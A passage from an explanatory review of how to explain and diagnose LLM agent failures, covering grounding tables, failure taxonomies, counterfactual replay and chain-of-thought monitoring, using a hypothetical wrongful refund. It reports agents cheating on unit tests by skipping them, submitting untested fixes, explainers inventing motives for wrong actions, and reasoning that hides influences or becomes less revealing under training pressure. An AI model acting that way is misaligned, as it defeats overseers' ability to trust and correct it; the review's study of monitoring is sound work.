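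| Find the purchase date | Genuine Gap | Externally Grounded | Externally Grounded | Fully Grounded |
| Establish that the order qualifies | Genuine Gap | Missed External Evidence | Externally Grounded | Fully Grounded |

The mismatch after cycle 2 arises because the trace already contained both figures, 60 days and 45 days, but the agent looked for notes on the customer before it paid. A careful employee might do the same, so Vineis and colleagues warn that a mismatch alone is not enough to conclude that anything failed.

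In the last column, every requirement has the best available label, even though the shop should have refused the refund. The table also can't show whether the grounds for the payment were the policy, the memory note or both. The note came back from a tool, so it would count as external evidence that the order qualifies, as the policy would, and the label would be the same in all three cases.

The method would work much better on a different fault. If the agent had skipped the order lookup in cycle 2, "Find the purchase date" would be Ungrounded when it paid, and a manager could find the problem without reading the log.

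### How people and a model scored the explanations

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on question answering, where the user's goal is fairly clear. They used 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that use tools, and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. They built two agents and ran both on all the questions. They also used a third agent's traces on the GAIA questions, which they took from TRAIL, a public collection.

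They compared the full method with two simpler ones. In the first, an LLM filled in the whole table from a single prompt, and the same narrator then wrote it up. In the second, an LLM summarised the trace directly. All three methods used the same small Gemini model. For 32 traces, a person also filled in the table, and people rated the explanations. A model from Meta's Muse Spark family also rated explanations.

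| Measure | Full method | Table from a single prompt | Direct summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the hand-made table (0 to 1) | 0.82 | 0.06 | No table |
| People: at least partly faithful to the trace | 100% | 87% | 48% |
| People: contains the essential information | 94% | 48% | 70% |
| People: good overall | 97% | 55% | 22% |
| Model judge: good overall | 91% | 68% | 83% |

The gap in the first row overstates the difference, because the hand-made table followed the method's own scheme and the scoring was strict, with one wrong pointer or label making a whole entry wrong. People still found 87% of the explanations written from the poor tables at least partly faithful. The ratings are better evidence, although they come from only 12 questions and the paper reports the direct summaries' overall score inconsistently, as 22% in its main results and 31% in an appendix. The full method scores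 much higher than either figure.

The match was lowest for the TRAIL traces, at 0.64, compared with 0.90 for the better of the two agents built for the study. The TRAIL traces mostly contain the agent's reasoning and don't show its tool calls explicitly. That may explain the lower score, and the same gap would be a problem in a company's log.

The last row is a reason for caution about checking explanations with another model. The judge rated 83% of the direct summaries favorably, although people mostly disliked them, and across all three methods it caught only 11 of the 33 explanations that people had rated poor overall. It did better at the narrower task of comparing each explanation with the full method's table, catching 14 of the 16 that people had found unfaithful to the trace. The table may therefore be as useful for checking explanations as for writing them. The study did not test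 whether readers could use these explanations to spot a bad run, which is what the shop's manager would want to do.

### A vocabulary for behaviour

The table tracks a goal but shows little about how the agent worked towards it. Two agents may settle the same requirements, one after a short search and the other after several dead ends. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common vocabulary, Act·onomy, for describing such differences.

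They collected 35 peer-reviewed papers on agents, and an LLM extracted 780 sentences in which researchers described what their agents do. They set seven papers aside for testing and dropped eight as off topic, which left 565 sentences from 20 papers. An LLM then suggested a category for each sentence, starting from an existing theory of how language agents are organised. Six of the co-authors divided up the suggestions and accepted, renamed, replaced or discarded them. The final set has 10 actions, such as retrieval, planning, evaluating and executing, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower "leaf" categories.

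The paper acknowledges two drawbacks of its source material. A sentence such as "the agent reflects" may describe what a designer intended rather than what the agent did, and researchers rarely write about the dull or accidental events that fill a real log.

To label a trace, an LLM picks out passages from the agent's reasoning and actions and gives each one an action, a sub-action and a leaf, with the quotation attached. Gao and colleagues measured how well labellers agree using Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

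| Level | Two people (90 quotations) | Three models (523 passages) | A person and a model (36 quotations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.79 |
| Sub-action | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| Leaf | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.27 to 0.33 |

People agree well on the ten broad actions but poorly on the leaf labels, where two people chose the same label for only 30% of quotations. The models agree with one another far more than people do at that level, but they may share biases, so their agreement is weak evidence that a leaf label is right. In the first version of the paper, Gao and colleagues reported agreement above 0.81 between their tool and human coders at every level. In the revised version, none of the figures for agreement between people and models is that high.

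Action-level labels are good enough to compare agents. Gao and colleagues labelled 100 traces from each of three systems. In SWE-agent, which repairs software, executing made up 29.5% of the labels and reasoning 15.7%. In HyperAgent, a multi-agent system for similar repairs, the figures were 17.3% and 24.0%. Label profiles from different samples of one system's traces resembled each other much more than they resembled another system's. The differences between systems are harder to interpret because the systems worked on different samples of tasks. None of the 100 HyperAgent traces appears in that system's list of solved tasks, so its profile may partly reflect how it behaves when it fails.

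The most interesting finding comes from the leaves, where the labels are least reliable. In one failed repair of Django, a framework for building websites, SWE-agent wrote that it would be prudent to test its changes, noted that it couldn't run a Django server, and submitted the work anyway. A count of tool calls would show only that the agent submitted a repair. Gao and colleagues then checked 32 further traces and found the same pattern in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. If the pattern were unrelated to the outcome, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time. The phrase "submit anyway" describes the Django run well, but the idea that this pattern makes agents fail is still a hypothesis.

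### Repeated cycles that make no progress

Some behaviour is visible only when one compares cycles. An agent may search, summarise, decide that it needs more information and search again, with no error at any point. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (2025) describes a method for finding such loops without labelled examples. The method first looks for explicit repetition in the sequence of nested calls, then compares the meaning of the agent's text to find steps that produce much the same content in different words.

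Neither kind of evidence is enough alone. A refund agent that works through ten orders will make the same call ten times and do something useful each time, so its calls look like a loop when they aren't one. An agent that rewords a failed search each time has the opposite profile. On 1,575 trajectories from a stock-market application, structure alone achieved an F1 score of 0.08 and meaning alone 0.28. The combination reached

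$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.62 \times 0.86}{0.62 + 0.86} \approx 0.72$$

where $P$, the precision, is the share of alarms that were correct and $R$, the recall, is the share of real loops that the method found. About four alarms in ten were false. An engineer could live with that when reviewing yesterday's traces, but a harness that stopped the agent at every alarm would interrupt a lot of honest work. All the trajectories came from one application, and the balance could be quite different elsewhere.

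### Rubrics and the Minimal Explanation Packet

Chaduvula and colleagues compare feature attribution with rubrics, where an LLM judge marks the rules that each run broke. Behaviour labels and loop alarms don't show whether an agent broke a rule.

Let $f_{i,r} = 1$ if run $i$ violates rule $r$, and $y_i = 1$ if the run succeeds. Their figure of 2.7 for failures to keep track of the task's state is then a ratio of two frequencies:

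$$\frac{P(f = 1 \mid y = 0)}{P(f = 1 \mid y = 1)} \approx 2.7$$

By Bayes' rule, a violation multiplies the odds of failure by the same 2.7. If half of all runs fail, then $2.7/3.7$, or about 73%, of runs with this violation fail, and the rest succeed. A violation marked on the rubric is therefore a good place for an investigator to start reading, but the mark doesn't show that the violation caused the failure.

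Chaduvula and colleagues propose delivering every explanation in a Minimal Explanation Packet, which contains the explanation, the evidence linked to it, and signals that help someone verify it. For a single prediction, the packet might hold a ranking of input features and a test of whether the ranking holds up under small changes to the input. For an agent, the evidence includes tool calls and snapshots of the agent's state, and the signals include rubric marks, checks that certain facts about the state hold throughout, and replays that show whether the agent behaves consistently. The packet can still include attribution scores, but a score for one step is informative only with a record of the agent's state and the tools it could have chosen, and a way of combining the steps.

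For the refund, the explanation would cite the 60-day policy and link to cycles 1, 2 and 4. Scoring against a rubric would probably reveal nothing wrong. A replay might show that the agent pays every time, which would make the behaviour look stable without identifying its cause. The useful check would compare the refund window in the agent's state with the one now in force. It would catch the mismatch at cycle 1 because it uses information from outside the trace.

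### Fluent accounts of wrong actions

In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested what happens when an LLM explains an agent with no such checks. The agent was a statistical program, not an LLM. It estimated electricity demand on the German grid, updated the estimate with each hourly reading and chose a small change in generation. At each step, an LLM received the previous estimate, the new reading, the new estimate, a forecast, the gap and the action, and wrote a one-sentence explanation of the action. The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini. The first two date from 2024 and are far behind current models.

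In one test, the researchers added 600 megawatts to every reading for ten hours. The program's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. None of the 30 explanations, ten from each model, flagged anything unusual. GPT-4o called one of the resulting increases a routine response to demand.

Zero out of 30 is weaker evidence of blindness than it looks. All 30 sentences describe a single episode, and the drift was only slightly larger than the program's ordinary error of 403 megawatts. Each prompt covered one hour, gave only the previous estimate for comparison, and told the model to focus on practical implications, not the mathematics. Raval and colleagues accept that a simple statistical alarm might have missed the drift too, and they didn't test one.

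The researchers also chose 20 cases per model in which the program had moved generation in the wrong direction, and asked the model why the program had done so. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the action in 16 cases (80%), and Gemini in 19 (95%). With only 20 cases each, the difference between the models could easily be chance. The models cited correct figures but presented the errors as caution about cost, smoothing of demand or following the forecast.

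Here too, the conditions made failure more likely. The prompt asked why the agent chose an action, which implies that it had a reason, and added that the choice was deliberate. An action counted as wrong if demand then moved the other way and the program's own planner had a better option in the opposite direction. The explainer saw neither the later demand nor the planner's ranking. The researchers also have no record of how they picked the cases, and they wrote down their definition of a wrong action only after the experiment. The rates should not be generalised to current models or other prompts. But a company could easily write a similar prompt, and its staff would then read confident explanations of mistaken actions without anyone having asked the model to look for mistakes. Investigators who use AI agents to read transcripts of a real incident face a similar risk.

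### What pointers to the trace can catch

Mandatory pointers of the kind Vineis and colleagues use would not have exposed the corrupted readings. GPT-4o cited an observed demand of 52,780 megawatts, and a pointer would have led to the same false number in the record, making the claim look supported. The refund agent's 60-day policy would pass the same check. To catch a false record, someone has to compare it with a second source, such as the current policy or an independent estimate of demand, which Raval and colleagues suggest but did not test.

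The invented motives may be easier to catch. The megawatt figures would pass a check because they were correct, but the record contained no statement that the program was being cautious about cost. A strict check that the cited text entails each claim should therefore remove the motive and leave a plain statement, such as that the program cut generation when the forecast was rising. An operator would be more likely to question that statement than the fluent version with the motive. Nobody has tried the method on these cases, and it would work only if the check covered the stated reasons as well as the numbers.

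Removing a false reason from an explanation does not reveal the true one. The grid program chose its action using a score it had computed for each option, but the explainer never received those scores. The researchers could have fixed this by adding them to the prompt, but an LLM agent produces no such list of scores for the shop to log. To learn whether the memory note mattered, the shop would have to delete it, rerun the agent from cycle 3 and see whether it still pays.

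## Finding the decisive step: annotated failures and replayed runs

A trace records a single run, and the same agent may act differently the next time. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent twice, without changing anything, on each of about 265 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero. Even so, the two runs had the same outcome on only 80% to 88% of tasks across three models.

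A trace is one sample from a distribution of possible runs. It shows what the agent did, but not how often the agent would do it again or what the agent would have done if it had read something else.

### One trace, five possible agents

Suppose the refund agent follows one of five simple rules. All five agents would pay in the run that took place, and each could have written the same sentence about the 60-day policy. They differ only in runs that did not take place:

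| The agent pays if | Original run | Policy corrected | Note removed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy allows it | Pays | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| A note approves it | Pays | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| Both hold | Pays | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Either holds | Pays | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Anyone asks | Pays | Pays | Pays | Pays |

The shop can't find out which row applies by reading the trace more carefully. The last two rows look the same until someone changes both entries at once.

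### What people mark in failed traces

Most research on locating failures relies on people who read traces and mark what went wrong. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, sorts failures into 14 types in three groups: problems with the specification, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result. Six experts annotated runs of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, revising the definitions until they agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.88). MAST's developers also built an LLM judge to label more traces than people could read.

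People can learn to label events consistently, as the kappa of 0.88 shows, but a labeled event may not have caused the run to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents' traces and found one of the failure types, step repetition, in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones for Gemini 3 Flash. An engineer trying to eliminate repetition in that system would be targeting a behavior that was slightly more common when the agent succeeded. The paper suggests that some repetition is a natural part of exploring a problem.

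LLM judges add another source of error. *MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a suite for testing multi-agent systems, gave three judge models the same final answers, correct answers and definitions of failure. The judges still disagreed about the finer-grained causes of failure, perhaps partly because they saw only the end of each run. A company that relies on a single judge would not see this disagreement.

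Newer taxonomies show how much the list of failures depends on the system studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their own private information. Three of MAST's types, including step repetition and loss of the conversation history, have no counterpart there because they assume a shared process. Other failures occur only when agents have separate principals, private information or separate machines. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers a much larger collection of 3,211 failed runs, using 26 narrow labels. A random sample of 50 runs was enough to find every broad category but only 81% of the narrow labels, and even 2,000 runs did not always contain all 26. Misreading a tool's output was among the rarest labels. A company that reviews 50 failed runs will probably see the main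 kinds of failure but may miss the specific kind that costs it the most.

### Locating errors in a trace

MAST classifies failures by kind. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), which supplied some of the traces for Vineis and colleagues, also records where each error occurs. Four annotators with experience of software engineering and log debugging went through 148 traces span by span and marked 841 errors in more than 20 categories. For each error, they recorded the location, evidence, a description and the level of impact. The traces come from runs on GAIA and on SWE-bench, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro. Each trace took nearly two hours, including four rounds of checking.

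Deshpande and colleagues measured agreement by having reviewers check 63 traces. The reviewers changed 5.3% of the spans from GAIA and 5.6% of those from SWE-bench. The researchers call this high agreement, which is a little generous. Only 575 of the 1,987 spans in the whole collection contain any error, so the reviewers changed roughly one span for every five with an error. The reviewers also started from existing labels, and people tend to disagree less when they review a label than when they choose their own.

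Many of the errors were probably not decisive. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the total, and the researchers had added constraints to the coding agent's prompt, such as limits on output length, to provoke mistakes. An agent that prints too much of a file has broken a rule but may still fix the bug. The annotators also checked only the trace.

The standard test asks a model to find these errors. Its strictest score, joint accuracy, is the share of the model's reported errors that match an annotation in both place and category. The best model in 2025 was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, repeated the test with newer models and then tried a different procedure:

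| Method | GAIA traces | SWE-bench traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace at once (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace at once (2026) | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, separate checks (2026) | 61.6% | 63.8% |

In the new procedure, GPT-5.4 scores each model call and tool call separately, for example on whether the reasoning is sound or whether a tool did its job. Other checks look across the whole run for problems such as repeated calls or departures from the plan. One GAIA trace shows why both are useful. The agent was supposed to find airflow figures in a YouTube video but made them up, and both kinds of check caught this. The checks on individual calls also caught a malformed tool call that the whole-run checks missed, while the whole-run checks caught poor searching and repeated failed attempts.

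Since the model is the same in the last two rows, the procedure must account for most of the improvement. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells software for evaluating AI. Their score also favours methods that report few errors, because it counts only the errors that a method reports. A method that reports one obvious error and misses five others gets full marks. On a measure that also penalises missed errors, but considers only category, the new procedure improved on GPT-5.4 with the whole trace by much less, scoring 0.55 and 0.70 out of 1 compared with 0.43 and 0.50.

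Madvil and colleagues say that their method exposes the "complete causal chain" of a failure. By default, it marks a run as failed if any check on any span fails, and then lists the failing spans. A harmless formatting error would appear in this list next to a fatal misreading. An engineer can use the list to see where to look, but not to determine which error made the agent fail the task.

### Asking for the decisive step itself

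*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems. The other, Magentic-One, is a team of five agents that people designed by hand. For each failure, an annotator named the agent most responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error.

Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure. They spent some of that time visiting the websites an agent had used, to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion. The final labels are therefore a consensus and show less uncertainty than the experts' original judgements.

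The main tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It was best at finding the right step when it read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but it still succeeded in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. When the model was not given the correct answer to the original task, none of the three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried beat random guessing of the step on the algorithm-built systems. Accuracy on steps fell to nearly zero for the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. These scores are weak evidence about current models, but they show that the right agent is much easier to name than the right step.

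The methods were more useful in aggregate. Across all of Magentic-One's failures, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first, but a customer who wants to know why a particular request failed needs more.

Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step formally. Let $Z$ be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that results from correcting the mistake of agent $i$ at step $t$. In a failed run, the decisive step $t^*$ is the smallest $t$ for which the corrected run succeeds:

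$$t^* = \min\,\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0\,\}$$

The definition describes an experiment, but the annotators did not carry one out. They read the log and imagined the corrected run.

The paper also leaves unclear what annotators should imagine happening after the correction. It says that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If every later action is right, correcting the first mistake will nearly always save the run, so the decisive step is the first mistake. In the refund run, an annotator who treated the stale policy as that mistake would choose cycle 1, because an agent that behaved correctly would refuse after reading the 30-day rule. But the real agent might still have read the note and paid.

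A more useful definition lets the agent continue in its own way, and allows for chance:

$$D_t = P(\text{fail} \mid \text{run before } t,\ a_t) - P(\text{fail} \mid \text{run before } t,\ \tilde{a}_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$, $\tilde{a}_t$ is the corrected action, and $D_t$ is how much the correction lowers the chance of failure. Steps can therefore be more or less decisive, which suits an agent that sometimes recovers from its mistakes and sometimes fails without an obvious one. The same subtraction works when an observation is changed instead of an action, such as when a policy is corrected.

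### Replay as an experiment

A trace alone doesn't reveal $D_t$, but investigators can estimate it by replaying the run. They first restore the run's state just before the point of interest, including the model's context, the model and harness versions, the list of tools, and the files and databases the tools will read. They then run the agent from that state many times without changing anything, to learn how often the outcome occurs by default. Finally, they run a second batch from the same state with one element changed.

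The agent has to regenerate everything after the change. If the investigator corrected the policy in cycle 1 but kept the old reasoning from cycle 4, the model's context would contain a 30-day rule followed by its own statement that the limit was 60 days. Keeping an encrypted block of reasoning can cause the same problem, because the block may contain the old figure where nobody can see it.

The unchanged batch is needed because an agent's outcome can change between runs without any edit. In the coding experiments of Liu and colleagues, 12% to 20% of tasks changed outcome with no edit, so a single edited rerun that ends differently is weak evidence that the edit had an effect.

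If the outcome occurs at rate $\hat{p}_0$ in $n_0$ unchanged runs and at rate $\hat{p}_1$ in $n_1$ edited runs, the estimated effect and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\hat{p}_0 - \hat{p}_1 \ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_0(1-\hat{p}_0)}{n_0} + \frac{\hat{p}_1(1-\hat{p}_1)}{n_1}}$$

The investigator should decide in advance what counts as the outcome. "Payment sent" is easy to count, but "the agent handled the customer badly" would need its own judge, which brings the usual problems with judges.

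Madvil and colleagues describe two diagnostic tools that already use replay. AgenTracer combines counterfactual replay with reinforcement learning, and Famas uses "spectrum-based" replays. In software engineering, spectrum-based methods run a program many times and look for the parts that are active more often when it fails. They find associations across runs without anyone having to change a step, so they give weaker evidence about causes than an edited replay does. Madvil and colleagues object that both tools work only on failed runs, concentrate on the single most suspicious step and can miss problems that occur together. They are promoting a rival product, but their objection about problems that occur together is serious, as the refund example shows.

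### The refund, replayed 80 times

Suppose the shop builds a copy of its system in which the payment tool only pretends to pay. It restarts the agent from the moment it asks for the policy and does so 20 times under each of four conditions. These counts are invented:

| Condition | Refunds paid in 20 runs | Fall in the payment rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 | | |
| Policy corrected to 30 days | 17 | 0.10 | −0.08 to 0.28 |
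| Memory note removed | 18 | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| Both changed | 2 | 0.85 | 0.69 to 1 |

For the corrected policy, the calculation is

$$0.95 - 0.85 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{20} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{20}} = 0.10 \pm 0.18$$

The interval includes zero, so the shop could not tell this result from chance. The same is true of the note. Changing both stops nearly all the payments, but an engineer who changed one thing at a time would conclude that neither mattered much and look for a third cause.

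The formula is crude for samples this small. In the last row it gives an upper limit slightly above 1, which the table caps at 1. Newcombe's method, which works better for rates near 0 or 1, leads to the same conclusion, with intervals of −0.11 to 0.31 for the policy and 0.58 to 0.93 for both changes.

The table can also be read in the other direction, starting from the version with both changes, where the agent pays 10% of the time. Putting back the old policy alone raises the rate to 90%, and putting back the note alone raises it to 85%. Either one was nearly enough to cause the payment, so neither was necessary. We would expect these results from the fourth agent in the earlier table, which pays if either condition holds, with a little randomness added. There is no single decisive step, so the shop has to fix both the file and the note.

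The agent also paid twice in the last row, despite a 30-day policy, an order from 45 days ago and no note. With only two such payments, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, so the shop would need more replays before deciding whether to worry.

The replays show that the policy and the note could each lead the agent to make the payment, but not which one it relied on in the original run, when it had both. It may have used only the policy, as it wrote, but would have used the note if the policy had forbidden the payment. Tests that alter a model's input to check its stated reasons have the same limitation whenever a second reason would have been enough to produce the same output.

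Finding a pair of causes is harder than testing a pair already suspected. The shop example had only two suspects, but a trace with 100 entries allows 100 single changes and 4,950 pairs of changes. Testing each pair 20 times would take 99,000 runs. An investigator can avoid most of these runs by removing every suspicious entry at once, checking that the behaviour stops, and then putting the entries back one by one. This works only if the real causes are among the entries removed.

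Small effects also take more runs to detect. If correcting the policy lowered the payment rate from 95% to 85%, the shop would need about 140 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of seeing the drop.

### Correcting an agent during the run

A different kind of experiment intervenes while the agent is still working. LivePlan, built by Liu and colleagues, monitors a coding agent for ten kinds of "drift", such as submitting a repair without testing it, repeating an action, or spending more than seven steps in a row on one phase. It uses fixed rules, not an LLM, to check each proposed action before the harness carries it out. For the more serious kinds of drift, such as skipping validation, LivePlan blocks the action and adds advice to the agent's context. For the other kinds, it lets the action go ahead and adds the advice afterwards.

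The advice usually comes from a second, stronger model. The agent's success rate was 5 to 15 percentage points higher with this advice, depending on the model and the benchmark. If correcting drift makes a run succeed, the drift presumably mattered. But advice from a stronger model can also help an agent that was not drifting, so the experiment has to separate the two effects.

Liu and colleagues ran versions of the system that help with this. One sends only fixed messages when it detects drift, for example telling the agent that it is repeating itself and should consider another action. Another consults the stronger model every five steps, whether or not the agent is drifting. The fairest comparison uses the SWE-bench Pro tasks on which the unchanged agent had the same outcome twice, since chance affects those less. The last three columns show the change in percentage points:

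| Agent's model | Solved unaided | Fixed messages on drift | Adviser every five steps | Adviser on drift (LivePlan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.8% | +0.5 | +4.1 | +7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.9% | +3.8 | +9.4 | +9.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53.0% | 0 | +1.3 | +3.4 |

The fixed messages are the cleanest test of whether drift mattered, because they contain no information about the bug. With them, DeepSeek gained one task out of 222, Gemini gained eight out of 213 and MiniMax gained none out of 234. For DeepSeek and MiniMax, there is almost no sign that pointing out the drift was enough to rescue a run. The drift could still have mattered, since an agent may ignore a general warning or not know what else to do.

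Most of the benefit seems to come from the adviser's knowledge. In one run, the adviser identified all five parts of the correct repair, but the agent still failed because it undid one of them. Such advice does far more than stop an agent from repeating itself. Detecting the drift mainly improves the timing of the advice. Compared with consulting the adviser every five steps, LivePlan solved seven more tasks with DeepSeek, one more with Gemini and five more with MiniMax. It also interrupted less often and, on the full set of tasks, caused fewer otherwise successful runs to fail. This is useful for fixing bugs, but it is only modest evidence about what had been making the agent fail.

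Liu and colleagues offer two further arguments that drift mattered. First, they read the runs that LivePlan had rescued and concluded that correcting drift was one of the reasons, but this judgement from traces has the same limits as any annotation. Second, they compared the order of phases in runs with and without LivePlan. The order was similar before the first piece of advice and less similar by the end, which they attribute to the advice. But two runs without LivePlan would probably also diverge over time, and the comparison includes no such pair as a baseline.

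LivePlan's runs also started from the beginning rather than from a saved state, so some had already diverged from the originals before the system intervened. A more precise test would save the state at the moment of drift, then continue from it many times with the fixed message and many times without it. Liu and colleagues recommend similar repeated paired runs for future work.

### What blocks replay in production

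The refund experiment works only if the shop can restore everything the agent saw. A test lab can often do this because it runs each task in a sandbox and can start a fresh copy. But a production agent reads live systems, and by the time someone complains, the order may have a new status, the customer may have written again and a website the agent visited may have changed. Saved tool outputs help only while the agent repeats its old calls. If an edited run leads it to look up a different order, the log won't contain the result.

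Actions with real effects are another obstacle to replaying runs. With the real payment tool, 56 replays could pay the same customer 56 times, so the shop needs a simulated one. It has to behave like the real tool, down to the wording of its replies, because a message such as "test mode: no payment made" would enter the model's context and could change what the agent does next. A month of email with suppliers is much harder to simulate than a single payment, because the suppliers would have replied differently to different messages.

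The original model may no longer be available, because providers retire old versions. Replaying the trace on the successor shows how the successor behaves. That may be what the shop cares about most, since the successor now handles refunds, but it doesn't explain the original payment. A company that runs an open-weight model can avoid this problem by keeping a copy.

A company can afford to test a few suspected causes after a serious mistake, but not to search every trace for causes that nobody suspects. The unaided coding agents in Liu and colleagues' main test cost between $0.05 and $0.78 per task, so 80 full reruns would cost between $4 and about $62. Testing all 4,950 pairs in a trace of 100 entries would cost roughly $5,000 to $77,000. Stronger models and longer runs would raise both figures.

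The hardest problem is choosing an edit whose results apply to real runs. Removing the memory note is harmless if the memory tool then returns "no notes", as it would for most customers. Replacing the note with a blank line, or with an instruction never to pay anyone, would put the agent in a situation it would not normally meet, and its reaction might have little to do with the original decision. Correcting the policy can cause a similar problem. If the shop changes "60 days" to "30 days" but leaves an example further down of a refund granted on day 50, the policy will contradict itself. The agent might pay because of the example, and the shop would wrongly count that run as evidence that the policy did not matter.

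## Written reasoning as evidence of why the agent acted

The replays could not show whether the refund agent had relied on the policy or the memory note in the original run. The trace contains one more piece of evidence. Just before it paid the refund, the model wrote, "45 days is within the 60-day policy, so the refund is allowed." How much the shop can learn from this sentence depends on how closely a chain of thought matches the computation behind an action.

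### Why the text can inform, and why it can mislead

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On a hard task, the chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, and a reader can see results that the model used.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests this on an agent that moves log files, some of them locked. The experimenters told the agent whether a file was locked, then told it that the lock had changed, and checked its next command. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, tended to act on the outdated information. It moved the file in 17 test pairs when the file was now locked, but in only 4 when it was now unlocked. When the experimenters supplied written reasoning, the next command depended strongly on it. Text written just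 before an action can therefore steer that action, which is a reason to take the refund agent's sentence seriously.

But the text need not name every influence on it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) points out that a complete account would amount to a transcript of the model's whole computation. The fair test is whether the text names the main factors. The model may also settle on an action before it writes anything, which would make the text a justification after the fact. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies this possibility for tool calls, building on evidence that models commit to some outputs internally before writing them.

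### Reasoning, summaries and later explanations

An investigator may receive the agent's original reasoning, a provider's summary of it, or an explanation the agent gave later when asked. Only the original reasoning could have shaped the action.

When a separate model summarises an agent's reasoning, the summary may serve a different purpose from the reasoning itself. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) suggests that such a model could summarise or sanitise the reasoning so that users don't see text that violates OpenAI's policies. A summariser used this way will leave things out by design. If the summary of the refund run doesn't mention the note, the shop can't tell whether the agent's reasoning never mentioned it or the summariser removed it.

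Reasoning summaries are sometimes missing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through the same interface that users get. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber runs. An empty reasoning field in a log is therefore poor evidence that the agent acted without reasoning.

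When someone asks an agent why it took an action, the agent's own model writes the explanation afterwards. The model rereads the transcript and gives an explanation consistent with it. It could give the same explanation even if it had acted for other reasons.

### Two results from 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI's researchers tested how much an agent's written reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating. They gave coding agents partly written programs and told them to make all the unit tests pass. Some agents cheated, for instance by adding code that skipped every test. The researchers used GPT-4o as the monitor, giving one version only the agents' actions and the other both the actions and the reasoning. The version with the reasoning caught nearly every cheat that the other caught, and many more. The cheats were often easy to catch because the agents wrote out their plans in phrases such as "Let's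 hack". The researchers also found that penalising a model in training when a monitor objects to its reasoning can make the reasoning less revealing without ending the behaviour.

Anthropic's study from the same year, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, was much less encouraging. It planted hints in questions, such as a remark that favoured one of the answers. If a model chose the hinted answer only when the hint was present, the hint had presumably changed its choice, and the study checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. According to the summary in *Mind the GAP* (2026), models mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it.

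The models in both studies are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. But the tasks still explain much of the contrast. An agent has to work out how to disable a set of tests, and that reasoning tends to end up in the text, whereas it can follow a hint without working anything out. In 2025, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued more generally that reasoning becomes monitorable when the model needs it to produce the answer. The refund agent's note is much more like a hint than a plan, because a model can follow the instruction "Approve this customer's refunds" without mentioning it.

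Planted hints are also artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead tests explanations of ordinary behaviour by changing the input and checking whether the behaviour changes. It found further cases where the chain of thought gave a wrong cause, and others where it left out an important part of the decision.

### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is a narrower idea than faithfulness. It asks only whether a reader of the text can predict some stated property of the behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published that December, measured it with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They fall into three types:

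| Type | What the monitor has to work out | A version for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a planted change affected the behaviour | Did the note affect the payment? |
| Process | Which steps the model took | Did the agent compare the order date with the policy? |
| Outcome-property | Whether the result has a property that researchers can check separately | Did the agent break a refund rule? |

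The usual score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) sets out, is

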